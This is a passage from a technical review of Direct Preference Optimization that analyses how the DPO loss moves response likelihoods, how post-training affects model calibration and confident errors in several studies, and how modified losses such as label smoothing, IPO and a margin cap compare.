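In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs, the win rate first rose and then declined as the preferred responses on held-out posts became less likely. They conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even necessary for improvement under the standard procedure. The refusal experiment fits the claim that a fall need not be a problem, since the filtered pairs gave better behaviour despite a large fall in likelihood. But improvement doesn't require a fall in DPO generally. With the gold responses, the preferred log-probability rose by 55 and 25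 nats and the models didn't lose their refusals. Other models had written those responses, so the premise about the reference model didn't apply.

The identity also does not determine which responses gain probability. Rafailov and colleagues examined this with a small artificial language in which a model makes three choices with three options each, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained a recurrent network on three example sequences, then ran DPO on a single preference pair. At β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, probability moved to a few sequences outside the pair, sometimes in large amounts. Repeating the run gave noticeably different results, as expected from a loss that constrains only the odds within the pair. They suggest that reaching the best policy may require some of this movement, but that too much can hurt performance.

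### Which response builds the margin

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured the two sides of the margin separately. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B on tasks about company filings with the US financial regulator, using LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices. This changed 0.034 per cent of the model's parameters. The training set had 549 pairs. In 378, the rejected response was a shortened version of an analysis without its numbers and dates. In the other 171, it was a call to a software tool with the same arguments as the chosen response but the wrong tool name. Training lasted 180 steps of eight pairs each, about 2.6 epochs, and Yuan repeated it with eight random seeds.

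The loss differed from ordinary DPO in two ways. It divided each response's log-probability by its number of tokens, and it added a supervised term, with a weight of 0.5, that rewards the model for making the preferred response more likely. β was 0.5. The rewards below are changes in log-probability per token, before multiplication by β. Yuan trained the model with its weights compressed to four bits each, then also measured the saved add-ons on the original 16-bit weights. The averages over seeds are as follows:

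| Training step | Preferred reward, 4-bit | Rejected reward, 4-bit | Margin, 4-bit | $\sigma(-m)$ at that margin | Preferred reward, 16-bit | Rejected reward, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–30 | −0.05 | −2.1 | 1.03 | 0.26 | −0.05 | −1.8 |
| 84–98 | −0.07 | −6.0 | 2.96 | 0.049 | −0.17 | −4.7 |
| 112–138 | 0.00 | −10.2 | 5.08 | 0.006 | −0.13 | −5.7 |
| 180 | +0.05 | −14.2 | 7.12 | 0.0008 | −0.03 | −5.9 |

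At the four checkpoints, the preferred reward stayed between −0.072 and +0.052 on the 4-bit weights, while the rejected reward fell to −14.2. The rejected reward accounted for at least 96 per cent of the margin. A reward of −14.2 means each token of the rejected text became about 1.5 million times less likely on average. For a text of 100 tokens, that adds up to 1,420 nats, compared with an average gap of about 38 nats in the Zephyr run. Length normalisation explains much of the difference, because the loss depends only on the average per token.

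The preferred response's flat log-probability is weak evidence about ordinary DPO, because the supervised term directly holds it up. Yuan acknowledges this and did not run the experiment without the term. In ordinary DPO with displacement, where the preferred response also loses probability, the rejected response's log-probability must fall by more than the gap grows. If the preferred response loses 10 nats while the gap grows by 20, the rejected response must have lost 30.

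The tool-call pairs resemble the case that worried Pal and colleagues, because the two responses differ only in a tool name. With the supervised term, the reward for the preferred calls didn't collapse, ending at +0.14 on the 4-bit weights and −0.04 on the 16-bit ones.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that better preferred responses consistently improved the trained model, whereas changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. So although the rejected responses supplied most of the margin in Yuan's run, that doesn't make them the more important half of the data, and the margin is a poor measure of what the model learns to write.

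### A small weight and a growing margin

Yuan reports margins instead of gradient sizes, but the gradient weight can be calculated from the margin. At the average margin, the weight fell from 0.5 to 0.0008 during training. The average weight over all pairs was probably higher, since pairs with small margins contribute the most to that average.

On the 4-bit weights, the margin nevertheless grew by roughly 0.04 per step, about as fast at the end as at the beginning. For an isolated pair under gradient flow, reaching a margin of 7.12 takes about 440 times as long as reaching 1.03. If reaching 1.03 takes 27 steps, reaching 7.12 would take around 12,000, but Yuan's runs took 180.

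AdamW, which Yuan used with a constant learning rate, could account for part of the difference, but not all of it, because its running average alone can sustain steady growth of only about 0.0005 per step. Yuan also capped the length of each gradient, which may have limited the early steps more than the later ones. The pairs also had a lot in common. Margins on held-out pairs averaged 6.98, nearly the same as on the training pairs, so the model had learned general patterns such as avoiding text without numbers. An update from a pair with a small margin could then also widen the margins of pairs whose own weights were close to zero, so a pair's weight is a poor guide to when its margin will stop changing.

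With the same add-ons on the 16-bit weights, the margin rose only from 2.81 to 2.95 over the last stretch, so most of the late growth depended on the compressed 4-bit weights used in training. The final rejected reward was −5.9, a factor of about 375 per token, compared with 1.5 million on the 4-bit weights. The 4-bit figures are the right ones for studying what the optimiser worked with, and the 16-bit figures are the right ones for predicting what happens if someone moves the add-ons to the original model.

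### When performance fell

Yuan also used the 4-bit weights to test the model at several points during training on three tasks with exact answers. Accuracy at extracting details from filings hardly changed, falling from 97.5 to 97.0 per cent. At writing tool calls, it fell from 98.8 to 95.2 per cent. In the third task, called router, the model had to assign each query to one of five categories, and its accuracy fell from 93.8 to 63.6 per cent.

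Most of the drop in router accuracy came before the margin peaked. Accuracy had fallen 8.6 points by step 20, when the average margin was 0.75. It reached its lowest recorded value near a margin of 3 in six of the eight runs, with an average of 58.7 per cent. The model often invented category names at that point, but did so less as training continued. Some of the early drop may reflect the abrupt start of training, because the learning rate had no warm-up. The most extreme probabilities for rejected responses came well after the largest drop in accuracy.

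The correct answers to the test questions also became less likely, even though the preferred responses in the training data did not. On the 16-bit weights, the correct answers lost an average of 0.15 nats per token in extraction, 1.04 in tool calls and 1.47 in router. The supervised term protected the responses it trained on, but this protection did not fully carry over to other tasks. The drop in log-probability was again a poor guide to behaviour. Router's correct answers lost only 1.4 times as much log-probability as those for tool calls, yet its accuracy fell more than eight times as far.

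On the extraction task, Yuan also compared correct answers with wrong ones in the same format. The log-probability of the correct answers fell by 0.10 to 0.23 nats per token, depending on the seed, while that of the wrong ones fell by 0.34 to 0.47. DPO made both less likely but increased the correct answers' advantage, an improvement that tracking only the correct answers would have missed.

The KL divergence on the correct extraction answers levelled off at about 0.08 nats per token near the end of training. Yuan describes this as drift that stops while the margin grows from 5 to 7, but the KL figures come from the 16-bit weights, where the margin had almost stopped growing too. They therefore don't show that a model can keep widening its margin without moving further from the reference model.

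### Extreme probabilities and wrong answers

These runs show that DPO can make rejected responses extremely unlikely, and that preferred responses can also become less likely from the first update. Researchers can also use the logs to find when a change happened, as they did for the early decline in summary quality. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, probability concentrated on the model's own greedy output, which is an increase in response confidence.

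Whether that increase is overconfidence depends on how often the greedy output is right, which can't be determined from log-probabilities alone. If a greedy answer's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.95, calibration improves on the types of question the model gets right 95 per cent of the time, but worsens on those it gets right 60 per cent of the time.

Yuan's router test comes closer to measuring overconfidence because it includes accuracy, but it tracks the probability of the correct category name rather than the name the model chose. After training, the model answered about 64 per cent of the questions correctly, but we can't tell from the recorded figures whether the average probability it gave its chosen answers was near 0.64 or far above it.

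## Calibration tests on released models before and after DPO

Testing whether training has made a model overconfident about facts requires questions with known answers. Two 2023 reports describe such tests on models that had not gone through DPO. Calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* show that, on a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after post-training, which included RLHF. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues found the same pattern in open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compared Llama and Llama 2 with two families of chat models built on them, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven tasks. Every chat model had a higher average ECE than the pretrained model it came from. The accuracy gap between the two versions shrank or reversed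 as the models got larger, but the calibration gap remained.

### How multiple-choice tests measure confidence

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured the ECE of several models that had. Their prompts list the options and end with an instruction to answer with a single letter. They take the probability that the model gives each letter as its next token and divide it by the total for all the letters:

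$$\hat p_j = \frac{\pi_\theta(j\mid x)}{\sum_{k\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\pi_\theta(k\mid x)}$$

The letter with the highest $\hat p$ is the model's answer, and that value is its confidence. With four options, the confidence can't be lower than 0.25.

He and colleagues leave out the division. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to A, 0.06 to B, 0.03 to C and 0.01 to D, with the other 0.60 going to openings such as "The" or "Let's". Its confidence in A is 0.75 by the first method and 0.30 by the second. He and colleagues explain the difference by separating uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the format of the response:

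$$\underbrace{0.30}_{\text{probability of A}} = \underbrace{0.75}_{\text{answer}}\times\underbrace{0.40}_{\text{format}}$$

Post-training changes both factors because it teaches a model how to respond as well as what to answer. Without example questions in the prompt, the pretrained models often didn't begin their responses with an answer letter, so they looked underconfident. Five examples settled the format and brought confidence close to accuracy, especially in the larger models. The chat models were overconfident with or without examples.

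The format can even reverse the result. When He and colleagues put the questions in a chat format without examples, the chat models were underconfident if the options had plain letters and overconfident if the letters were in parentheses. A parenthesis at the end of the prompt makes a letter the natural next token, which removes much of the uncertainty about format. Xiao and colleagues divided each letter's probability by the total for the letters, which has a similar effect, so their figures mostly reflect uncertainty about the answer.

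### Results after DPO

Xiao and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 questions from three sources: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects; MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams; and OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science. They also used 2,000 school science questions from ARC-Challenge. They sorted the answers into 10 bins for their main results and 14 bins for a second set of results.

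| Model | Accuracy, mixed questions | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 14 bins | ECE on ARC, 10 bins | ECE on ARC, 14 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 62% | 0.195 | 0.186 | 0.121 | 0.119 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62% | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.091 |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.132 | 0.135 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 43% | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.085 | 0.089 |

In Xiao and colleagues' plot of accuracy against confidence, the Tülu 3 model was clearly overconfident. The ECE limits how far its average confidence could exceed its overall accuracy, because the ECE is at least as large as the difference between the two, however the bins are drawn. If both ECE figures for Tülu 3 come from the same predictions, its average confidence on the mixed questions was at most about 0.81, while its accuracy was 0.62.

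The number of bins makes no difference when every bin is overconfident, since the ECE is then average confidence minus accuracy. OLMo 2's ECE on ARC fell by almost a third with 14 bins. Either the model was underconfident in some confidence ranges or the two figures come from different predictions, so differences of a few hundredths between models mean little. ECE also varies by subject. He and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat's ECE ranges from 0.05 on MMLU's high-school government questions to 0.37 on its moral scenarios.

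Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose models with notably poor calibration, so these results are not typical of DPO models. They left out the official Llama-3.1-8B, which was decently calibrated in their tests and had no clear checkpoints for each training stage.

The label "DPO" is also doubtful for Tülu 3. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Xiao and colleagues describe theirs as the DPO version, but their link leads to the final model, which was trained further with reinforcement learning after DPO. If that is the model they tested, its ECE of 0.195 reflects the effects of both DPO and reinforcement learning.

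A high ECE after DPO also does not show that DPO raised it. Xiao and colleagues report ECE for the Tülu 3 lineage from pretraining onwards, but for the other three models they report it only after alignment.

### Was Vicuna trained on preferences?

Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as a model trained with RLHF, but their appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared online, and mentions no preference training. On UltraFeedback, Vicuna gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in only 23 per cent of pairs, compared with 71 to 75 per cent for the three DPO models. This low rate is also weak evidence that Vicuna had no preference training, though training on very different preferences could have the same result.

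If supervised fine-tuning was Vicuna's only post-training, its poor calibration did not come from DPO or RLHF. Its ECE is 0.142, only slightly better than OLMo 2's 0.156. Supervised fine-tuning may not have caused all of the error either, because the comparison leaves out the pretrained Llama 2, which has some calibration error of its own.

### Following one model through its stages

Checkpoints from successive training stages of the same model give better evidence. He et al. tested two such series on MMLU without examples in the prompt. The first, AlpacaFarm, was Llama-1 7B trained with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. The model's confidence rose at both stages.

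The second lineage runs from Mistral 7B through supervised fine-tuning to Zephyr. Confidence did not change during supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply with DPO, while accuracy improved little. The supervised checkpoint was the only post-trained model in the study that kept the calibration of its pretrained version. Judging by its training log, the same Zephyr model was overconfident about which response a judge would prefer, as well as about its answers.

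Huang and colleagues tested the stages of Zephyr and Tülu 3 on questions that call for a short written answer. They used 22,267 questions, of which 12,509 came from PopQA, a set about people, places and works that includes many obscure ones, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, which trivia enthusiasts wrote. The model always wrote its most likely next token. Its confidence in an answer of $T$ tokens was the geometric mean of their probabilities:

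$$\bar p = (p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T)^{1/T}$$

An answer counts as confident if $\bar p$ is at least 0.95. One confident error, for example, named Ian Fleming as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, which John le Carré wrote. A computer marked the answers by matching them against lists of accepted names, which could count unusual but correct names as errors. Two annotators therefore checked 500 confident errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong.

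In the Tülu 3 results below, the counts of right answers and the shares are calculated from the percentages that Huang and colleagues report.

| Stage completed | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong | First-token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 1,450 | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 2,950 | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
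| DPO | about 4,740 | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 5,480 | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

The share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled from pretraining to the final model. The number of confident errors grew almost fourteenfold, but that exaggerates the loss of reliability because the model also became confident about many more correct answers. DPO added a net 363 wrong and about 1,790 right answers to the confident group, so about 17 per cent of the additions were wrong. The figure was about 11 per cent for supervised fine-tuning and about 24 per cent for reinforcement learning.

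The most harmful stage depends on the measure. DPO added the largest number of confident errors, but supervised fine-tuning increased them by the largest factor, 4.1, compared with 2.4 for DPO and 1.4 for reinforcement learning. The share of wrong answers rose by about four percentage points in each of the first two stages and by two in the last.

### Was Tülu 3 overconfident?

Only the pretrained model is wrong on no more than 5 per cent of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. A higher error rate doesn't by itself show overconfidence, because confidence here is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the probability of the whole answer is lower. Three tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give an answer with a probability of 0.86, so calibrated answers just above the threshold could be wrong up to 14 per cent of the time.

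Most confident answers presumably lie well above the threshold. If their geometric means averaged about 0.975, halfway between the threshold and 1, a three-token answer would have a probability of about 0.93, and a calibrated model would get about 7 per cent of such answers wrong. By this rough standard, the supervised checkpoint is close to calibrated and the later ones are overconfident. The average of 0.975 is a guess, and a different average would change the expected error rate.

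A first-token entropy of 3.63 nats equals that of an even choice among about 38 tokens. The equivalent number of tokens falls to about 17 after supervised fine-tuning, 9 after DPO, and 7 after reinforcement learning. The fall in entropy does not depend on the 0.95 threshold, but part of it probably reflects format. Training a model to start with the name itself, instead of "The" or a quotation mark, lowers the entropy even if the model's knowledge of the subject and confidence in the answer do not increase.

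### Why Zephyr's errors seem to explode

In the Zephyr lineage, the number of confident errors went from 186 to 13 and then to 655. Huang and colleagues describe the last step as a nearly fiftyfold increase due to DPO, but the answers also changed greatly in length:

| Stage completed | Average length of right / wrong answers (tokens) | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
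|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.0 / 3.2 | 13.0% of questions | 186 | 6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.6 / 12.5 | 0.36% of questions | 13 | 14% |
| DPO | 29.3 / 40.9 | 15.0% of questions | 655 | 17% |

The supervised model answered in sentences, and a sentence contains many tokens that could easily have been different. A three-token name with a probability of 0.97 per token counts as a confident answer on its own. In a sentence with eight other tokens at 0.85 each, the geometric mean drops to 0.88, below the threshold. If DPO then raises those eight tokens to 0.98, the mean rises to 0.98 and the answer counts as confident again, even though the model's confidence in the name hasn't changed.

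Confident correct answers also collapsed and then recovered. Between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, they became about 42 times as common, while confident errors became about 50 times as common. The share of confident answers that were wrong therefore rose only from about 14 to 17 per cent. That rise is uncertain because the 14 per cent figure comes from 13 errors among about 93 confident answers, which is compatible with a true share of roughly 8 to 22 per cent.

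The threshold matters as much as the length. Huang and colleagues point out that when they lower it to 0.80, the supervised checkpoint has 1,473 confident errors, more than the pretrained model's 1,341. The supervised model's apparently low overconfidence therefore results from their original choice of threshold. They acknowledge this but still treat the jump from 13 to 655 as evidence of DPO's effect, although the 13 depends just as much on the threshold.

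A fixed threshold also admits long answers with a lower total probability than short ones. At a geometric mean of 0.95 per token, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.86 and a 30-token answer has a probability of 0.21. The count for Zephyr after DPO therefore includes responses that the model would often word differently if sampled again.

The 32-token limit also cut many of Zephyr's answers short, with 49 per cent reaching it. When Huang and colleagues raised the limit to 64 tokens, 35 per cent still reached it, but the rate of confident errors hardly changed (2.99 per cent of all questions before, 3.10 per cent after). Cutting answers short is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

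Huang and colleagues propose first-token entropy as a measure that response length can't distort. In the Zephyr lineage, it fell from 3.15 to 1.98 nats with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.70 with DPO. They describe the first token as the point where the model selects its answer. That is plausible for Tülu 3, whose answers average about three tokens, but a response of 30 or 40 tokens probably starts with ordinary words, so its first-token entropy may mostly reflect how the model starts a sentence. The multiple-choice results from He and colleagues are better evidence that DPO made Zephyr more confident about answers, because every answer in that test is a single letter.

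### Conflicting results in *The Alignment Paradox*

Huang and colleagues also compared five pretrained models with the finished chat models from the same developers. In their main results, the ECE was 0.02 to 0.10 for the pretrained models and 0.26 to 0.40 for the chat models, and confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the chat models. Each comparison covers the developer's entire post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of DPO.

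The preprint contradicts itself on whether post-training made the models more or less accurate. In the main results, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 55.3 to 45.6 per cent, but in a breakdown by dataset, it rose from 32.1 to 42.8 per cent on PopQA and from 48.6 to 62.1 per cent on TriviaQA. Weighting these by the number of questions gives an increase from about 39 to 51 per cent on what should be the same test. The results for the other models that appear in both sets conflict in the same way.

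Interpreting the ECE depends on whether accuracy rose or fell after DPO. If accuracy fell by 10 points, the calibration gap would widen by 10 points even if the models had become no more confident. If accuracy rose by 12 points, some of the added confidence would be justified. The ECE rises in both sets of results, but they differ in how much of that rise comes from worse answers.

The error counts conflict too. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B makes 38 confident errors in the main results, 23 in the breakdown and 63 in the comparison of stages. The comparison of stages is internally consistent, and its steady upward trend for Tülu 3 is too large to come from differences of this size, but its exact figures need an independent check.

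### How much comes from the chat template?

Chat models normally receive each question inside a template, with markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. To find out how much of the added confidence depended on the template, Huang and colleagues also gave three chat models the questions without it. The last column of this table, calculated from their counts, shows the share of the increase over the pretrained model that remained without the template.

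| Model | Confident errors, pretrained | Chat model with template | Chat model without template | Share of increase that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, removing the template eliminated most of the increase in overconfidence for two of the three models. This shows that a chat model can be much less confident outside the format in which its developers trained it. They conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the overconfidence. Attributing most of it to either the weights or the template is not quite right, because the template has an effect only through weights that learned to respond to it.

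The prompts also differed between the pretrained and chat models. Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompts as identical to those for the pretrained models, but their appendix shows that the pretrained models' prompts had an instruction to give only the name, followed by two solved examples. The prompts for chat models without a template had neither. He and colleagues found that examples in the prompt strongly affect the confidence of pretrained models, so leaving them out of the chat models' prompts could have lowered those models' error counts.

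### Repeated answers and stated confidence

Another way to measure confidence is to ask a question several times and see how often the answer changes. Huang and colleagues did this for 1,000 confident errors from Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with ten samples per question. At a temperature of 0.7, a moderately random setting, 68 and 72 per cent of the errors persisted. Agreement between samples barely distinguished confident errors from confident correct answers.

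This is a practical problem for anyone who uses agreement between samples to catch errors, but it is weak evidence that post-training reduces the diversity of answers. Huang and colleagues selected answers to which the model already gave very high probabilities, and such answers usually recur when the model samples again. Confidence also varies little within that group, so it is of little use to a detector.

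A model's stated confidence may also be better calibrated than its token probabilities. Tian and colleagues (2023), cited by He and colleagues, found this when they prompted chat models to state their confidence. A model that is overconfident by one measure therefore need not be overconfident by the other.

### Separating the loss from the data

Comparing checkpoints before and after a DPO stage measures the combined effect of a new loss, new prompts and responses, and usually a different learning rate and number of steps. The preference labels may matter as much as the loss. If judges prefer a firm but wrong answer ("Ian Fleming") to a hesitant but correct one ("I'm not sure, perhaps John le Carré"), any method that learns their preferences well will make the model more assertive and, in this case, wrong.

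An experiment by He and colleagues separates some of these factors. They trained Llama-1 7B on a simple task in which the question names an English word and the model picks the option that contains it. They then measured its calibration on MMLU, which the training had not covered. All the DPO runs used the same loss on different kinds of pairs:

- In DPO-Choice, the two responses had the same format but different letters, such as "(A)" and "(B)".
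- In DPO-Format, they had the same letter in different formats, with "(A)" preferred to "It's (A)".
- In DPO-Mixed, both the letter and the format differed.

DPO-Choice made the model more overconfident on MMLU than any other version of the training did. After DPO-Format, the model's accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU stayed close to those of the pretrained model with examples in its prompt. DPO-Format still raised accuracy on the simple task from 70 to 96 per cent, while DPO-Choice raised it to 100 per cent.

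The gradient suggests why. When the two responses in a pair are "(A)" and "(B)", the update raises the probability of one letter relative to the other, and the MMLU test measures confidence from the same kind of choice. When the responses are "(A)" and "It's (A)", training raises the letter's probability in one context and lowers it in a similar one, so much of the effect on the letter cancels.

He et al. also tried supervised fine-tuning on the same task. Computing the loss only on the letters made the model overconfident on MMLU, but computing it only on the format did not. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected responses, reference model or sigmoid weight, so overconfidence can arise without them. In this experiment, it depended mostly on whether training changed the model's choice between answers. He et al. regard the experiment as a proof of concept, since the task was artificial and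 training changed only small add-on matrices. Real preference pairs usually differ in content, tone, length and format at once.

Comparing released models across their training stages gives similar results. Confident errors in Tülu 3 quadrupled during supervised fine-tuning and rose another 37 per cent during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which uses no preference pairs. In AlpacaFarm, confidence rose during both supervised fine-tuning and PPO. Overconfidence can therefore grow during several kinds of training, including DPO. Zephyr is the clearest case in which it grew during DPO and not before.

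To measure the effect of the DPO loss itself, researchers would have to train several models from the same checkpoint on the same pairs for the same number of steps, changing only the loss. One useful control would be further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. In Tülu 3, for example, this fine-tuning might also have produced some of the 363 confident errors that appeared during DPO.

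The effect of DPO also depends on the starting checkpoint, because squeezing is stronger when a model's probabilities are already concentrated. Supervised fine-tuning had narrowed Tülu 3's first-token choices before DPO began, so the same loss on the same pairs could have a different effect on a model that started with more spread-out probabilities.

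## Experiments that change the loss and compare the results

Several experiments come close to a controlled comparison, which released checkpoints can't provide. They train copies of one checkpoint on the same preference pairs and change one term of the loss, so a consistent difference between the resulting models must come from that term.

Changing the loss usually also changes how far a model moves from the reference model in a given number of steps, so a model trained with the altered loss may be less confident only because it moved less. In that case, stopping ordinary DPO earlier might have worked just as well. It also helps to test the starting checkpoint, because measuring how much overconfidence DPO added requires that comparison.

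### Losses with a finite target

Label smoothing treats every label as if it were slightly doubtful. It gives the preferred response a target probability of $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The label-smoothed loss is the loss for a pair on which judges disagree, with $1-\varepsilon$ in place of $p$, so its minimum is at $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$, where $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With ε at 0.1, the minimum is at a margin of 2.2, and the gradient pushes any higher margin back down. At β = 0.1, that margin corresponds to a change of 22 nats in the log-odds between the two responses, so training can still multiply the odds by 3.5 billion. At β = 0.01, the change is 220 nats. Label smoothing therefore limits preference confidence directly, but how tightly it limits the odds depends on β.

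The right amount of smoothing depends on how much the model memorises. Suppose each pair has one label, 80 per cent of judges would prefer the same response, and ε is set to 0.2 to match the share who disagree. A model that memorises the labels then gives each labelled winner a preference confidence of 0.8. This is still overconfident, because a second judge would agree with the first only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68$ per cent of the time. A model that learns general rules averages over many labels, so its preference confidence is 0.68 where 0.8 would be correct, which makes it underconfident.

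IPO, the remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed for DPO's unlimited margins, sets a target for the gap itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

The constant τ plays the role of β in DPO. At τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats. The gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, reaches zero at the target and reverses beyond it. If a fraction $p$ of judges prefer the first response, the loss is lowest at a gap of $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. For $p$ = 0.8 and τ = 0.1, that gap is 3 nats, or a factor of 20 in the odds. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss would be lowest at a factor of about a million.

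In the toy problem with three ranked responses, DPO moved nearly all the probability to the best one at every β. Minimising the IPO loss on the same three comparisons gives neighbouring responses a gap of $1/(3\tau)$ in log-probability relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives all three equal probability, the best response ends with 45 per cent of the probability at τ = 1 and 96 per cent at τ = 0.1. So τ does limit movement away from the reference model, as intended, but a small τ still permits strong concentration.

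Both remedies need one setting and almost no extra computation. Neither rules out likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues also observed with IPO. The formulas don't take into account whether an answer is true, so we can't tell from the algebra whether factual calibration improves.

### A cap on the margin

Huang and colleagues tested a related change on factual questions. Their loss is the same as DPO's up to a maximum margin and flat beyond it:

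$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\min(m,\,M_{\max})\big), \qquad M_{\max} = M_0\,e^{-\gamma H/\log|V|}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the reference model's first token, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the cap is lower when the reference model is less certain. With the main text's values of $M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$, the cap for Mistral-7B-Instruct is about 3.5, or 35 nats at β = 0.1. Elsewhere the preprint gives $M_0 = 3.0$ and $\gamma = 2.0$ for the same training, which would put the cap at about 2.5.

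A pair whose margin is above the cap contributes nothing to the gradient. Under DPO its weight would already be 0.03 or less, so the cap removes only weak updates, but these can add up over many steps. Unlike label smoothing, the cap doesn't pull a margin back down if updates on other pairs raise it further.

Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with each loss for ten epochs on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They tested both models on the same trivia questions as the released models, with the same threshold for confident errors.

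| Training | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, capped | ECE, DPO | ECE, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 8 epochs | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 epochs | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

By the eighth epoch, the number of confident errors had risen by almost half under DPO and fallen slightly under the cap. DPO also made the model less accurate, but the extra errors explain only a small part of this difference. If the DPO model's wrong answers after ten epochs had been confident as often as the capped model's, it would have made about 1,610 confident errors instead of 2,137. This is good evidence that long training with an unlimited margin makes a model more confident in wrong answers.

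Training for one epoch has a much smaller effect. The starting checkpoint already made 1,615 confident errors. DPO added 15, and training with the cap produced 39 fewer than DPO. The same preprint reports a second set of one-epoch results whose counts differ from these by 11, so the increase of 15 may be noise. Developers normally run DPO for far fewer than ten epochs.

### What the cap did to calibration

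The ECE figures don't reliably show whether something besides the margin damaged calibration, because the preprint gives conflicting values after one epoch. One set has ECE rising from 0.279 after one epoch to 0.363 after ten, even with the cap. In a comparison of β values, however, runs with the same one-epoch error counts of 1,630 and 1,591 have ECEs of 0.377 and 0.362. These higher values fit better with the starting checkpoint's ECE of 0.357. The lower ones would mean that one epoch of either loss improved calibration sharply before further training made it worse. If 0.362 is correct, ECE hardly changed over the next nine epochs with the cap, so the apparent rise isn't evidence of a second cause.

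Comparing the two models at the same epoch is safer. After ten epochs, the capped model's ECE is 4.7 points lower and its accuracy is 4.7 points higher. If both models were overconfident in every bin, ECE would equal average confidence minus accuracy, and both would have an average confidence of about 0.84. The capped model's lower ECE would then come entirely from its higher accuracy. After eight epochs, about two points of its 5.9-point ECE advantage would come from lower confidence. The cap was therefore much better at reducing near-certain errors than at reducing average confidence.

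The cap also seems to have made confidence more informative. Huang and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, among answers above the 0.95 threshold. The rate was 0.61 for the reference model, 0.56 for the DPO model and 0.71 for the capped model, where chance would give 0.5.

Adjusting for entropy made little difference. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, a constant cap gave 142 confident errors, nine versions with the adjustment gave 138 to 143, and DPO gave 153. The starting checkpoint had 140.

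Results also varied between models. On a Llama 3.1 checkpoint, confident errors rose from 102 to 132 between the first and second epochs of DPO, but only from 91 to 94 with the cap. On Qwen3-8B, where the first token's lead stayed stable under DPO, the capped model made about 3 per cent more confident errors than the DPO model. Huang and colleagues attribute the stable lead to Qwen's high first-token entropy of 1.65 nats. This explanation looks weak because the Llama model's entropy was not much lower after one epoch, at 1.48 nats, and its confident errors still grew.

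The cap did not visibly lower scores on general benchmarks. On MMLU, the ten-epoch capped model scored 62.7 per cent and the DPO model 61.8. Huang and colleagues, who also designed the cap, don't report whether judges liked the capped model's responses as much as the DPO model's, so the cap may harm preference learning in ways these benchmarks don't measure.

### Weaker pushes on unlikely responses

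Other changes leave the margin unlimited but reduce the push on rejected responses that are already rare, which is where squeezing is strongest. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate:

$$m_{\text{gate}} = \beta\,\big(r_w - g\,r_l\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the changes in the two log-probabilities since the start of training, and $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The gate $g$ is 0.99 at $s = 0.2$, 0.5 at $s = 0.1$, and 0.08 at $s = 0.05$. Training treats $g$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so the gradient doesn't push the model to change $g$. A second version replaces the geometric mean with the probability of the response's least likely tokens.

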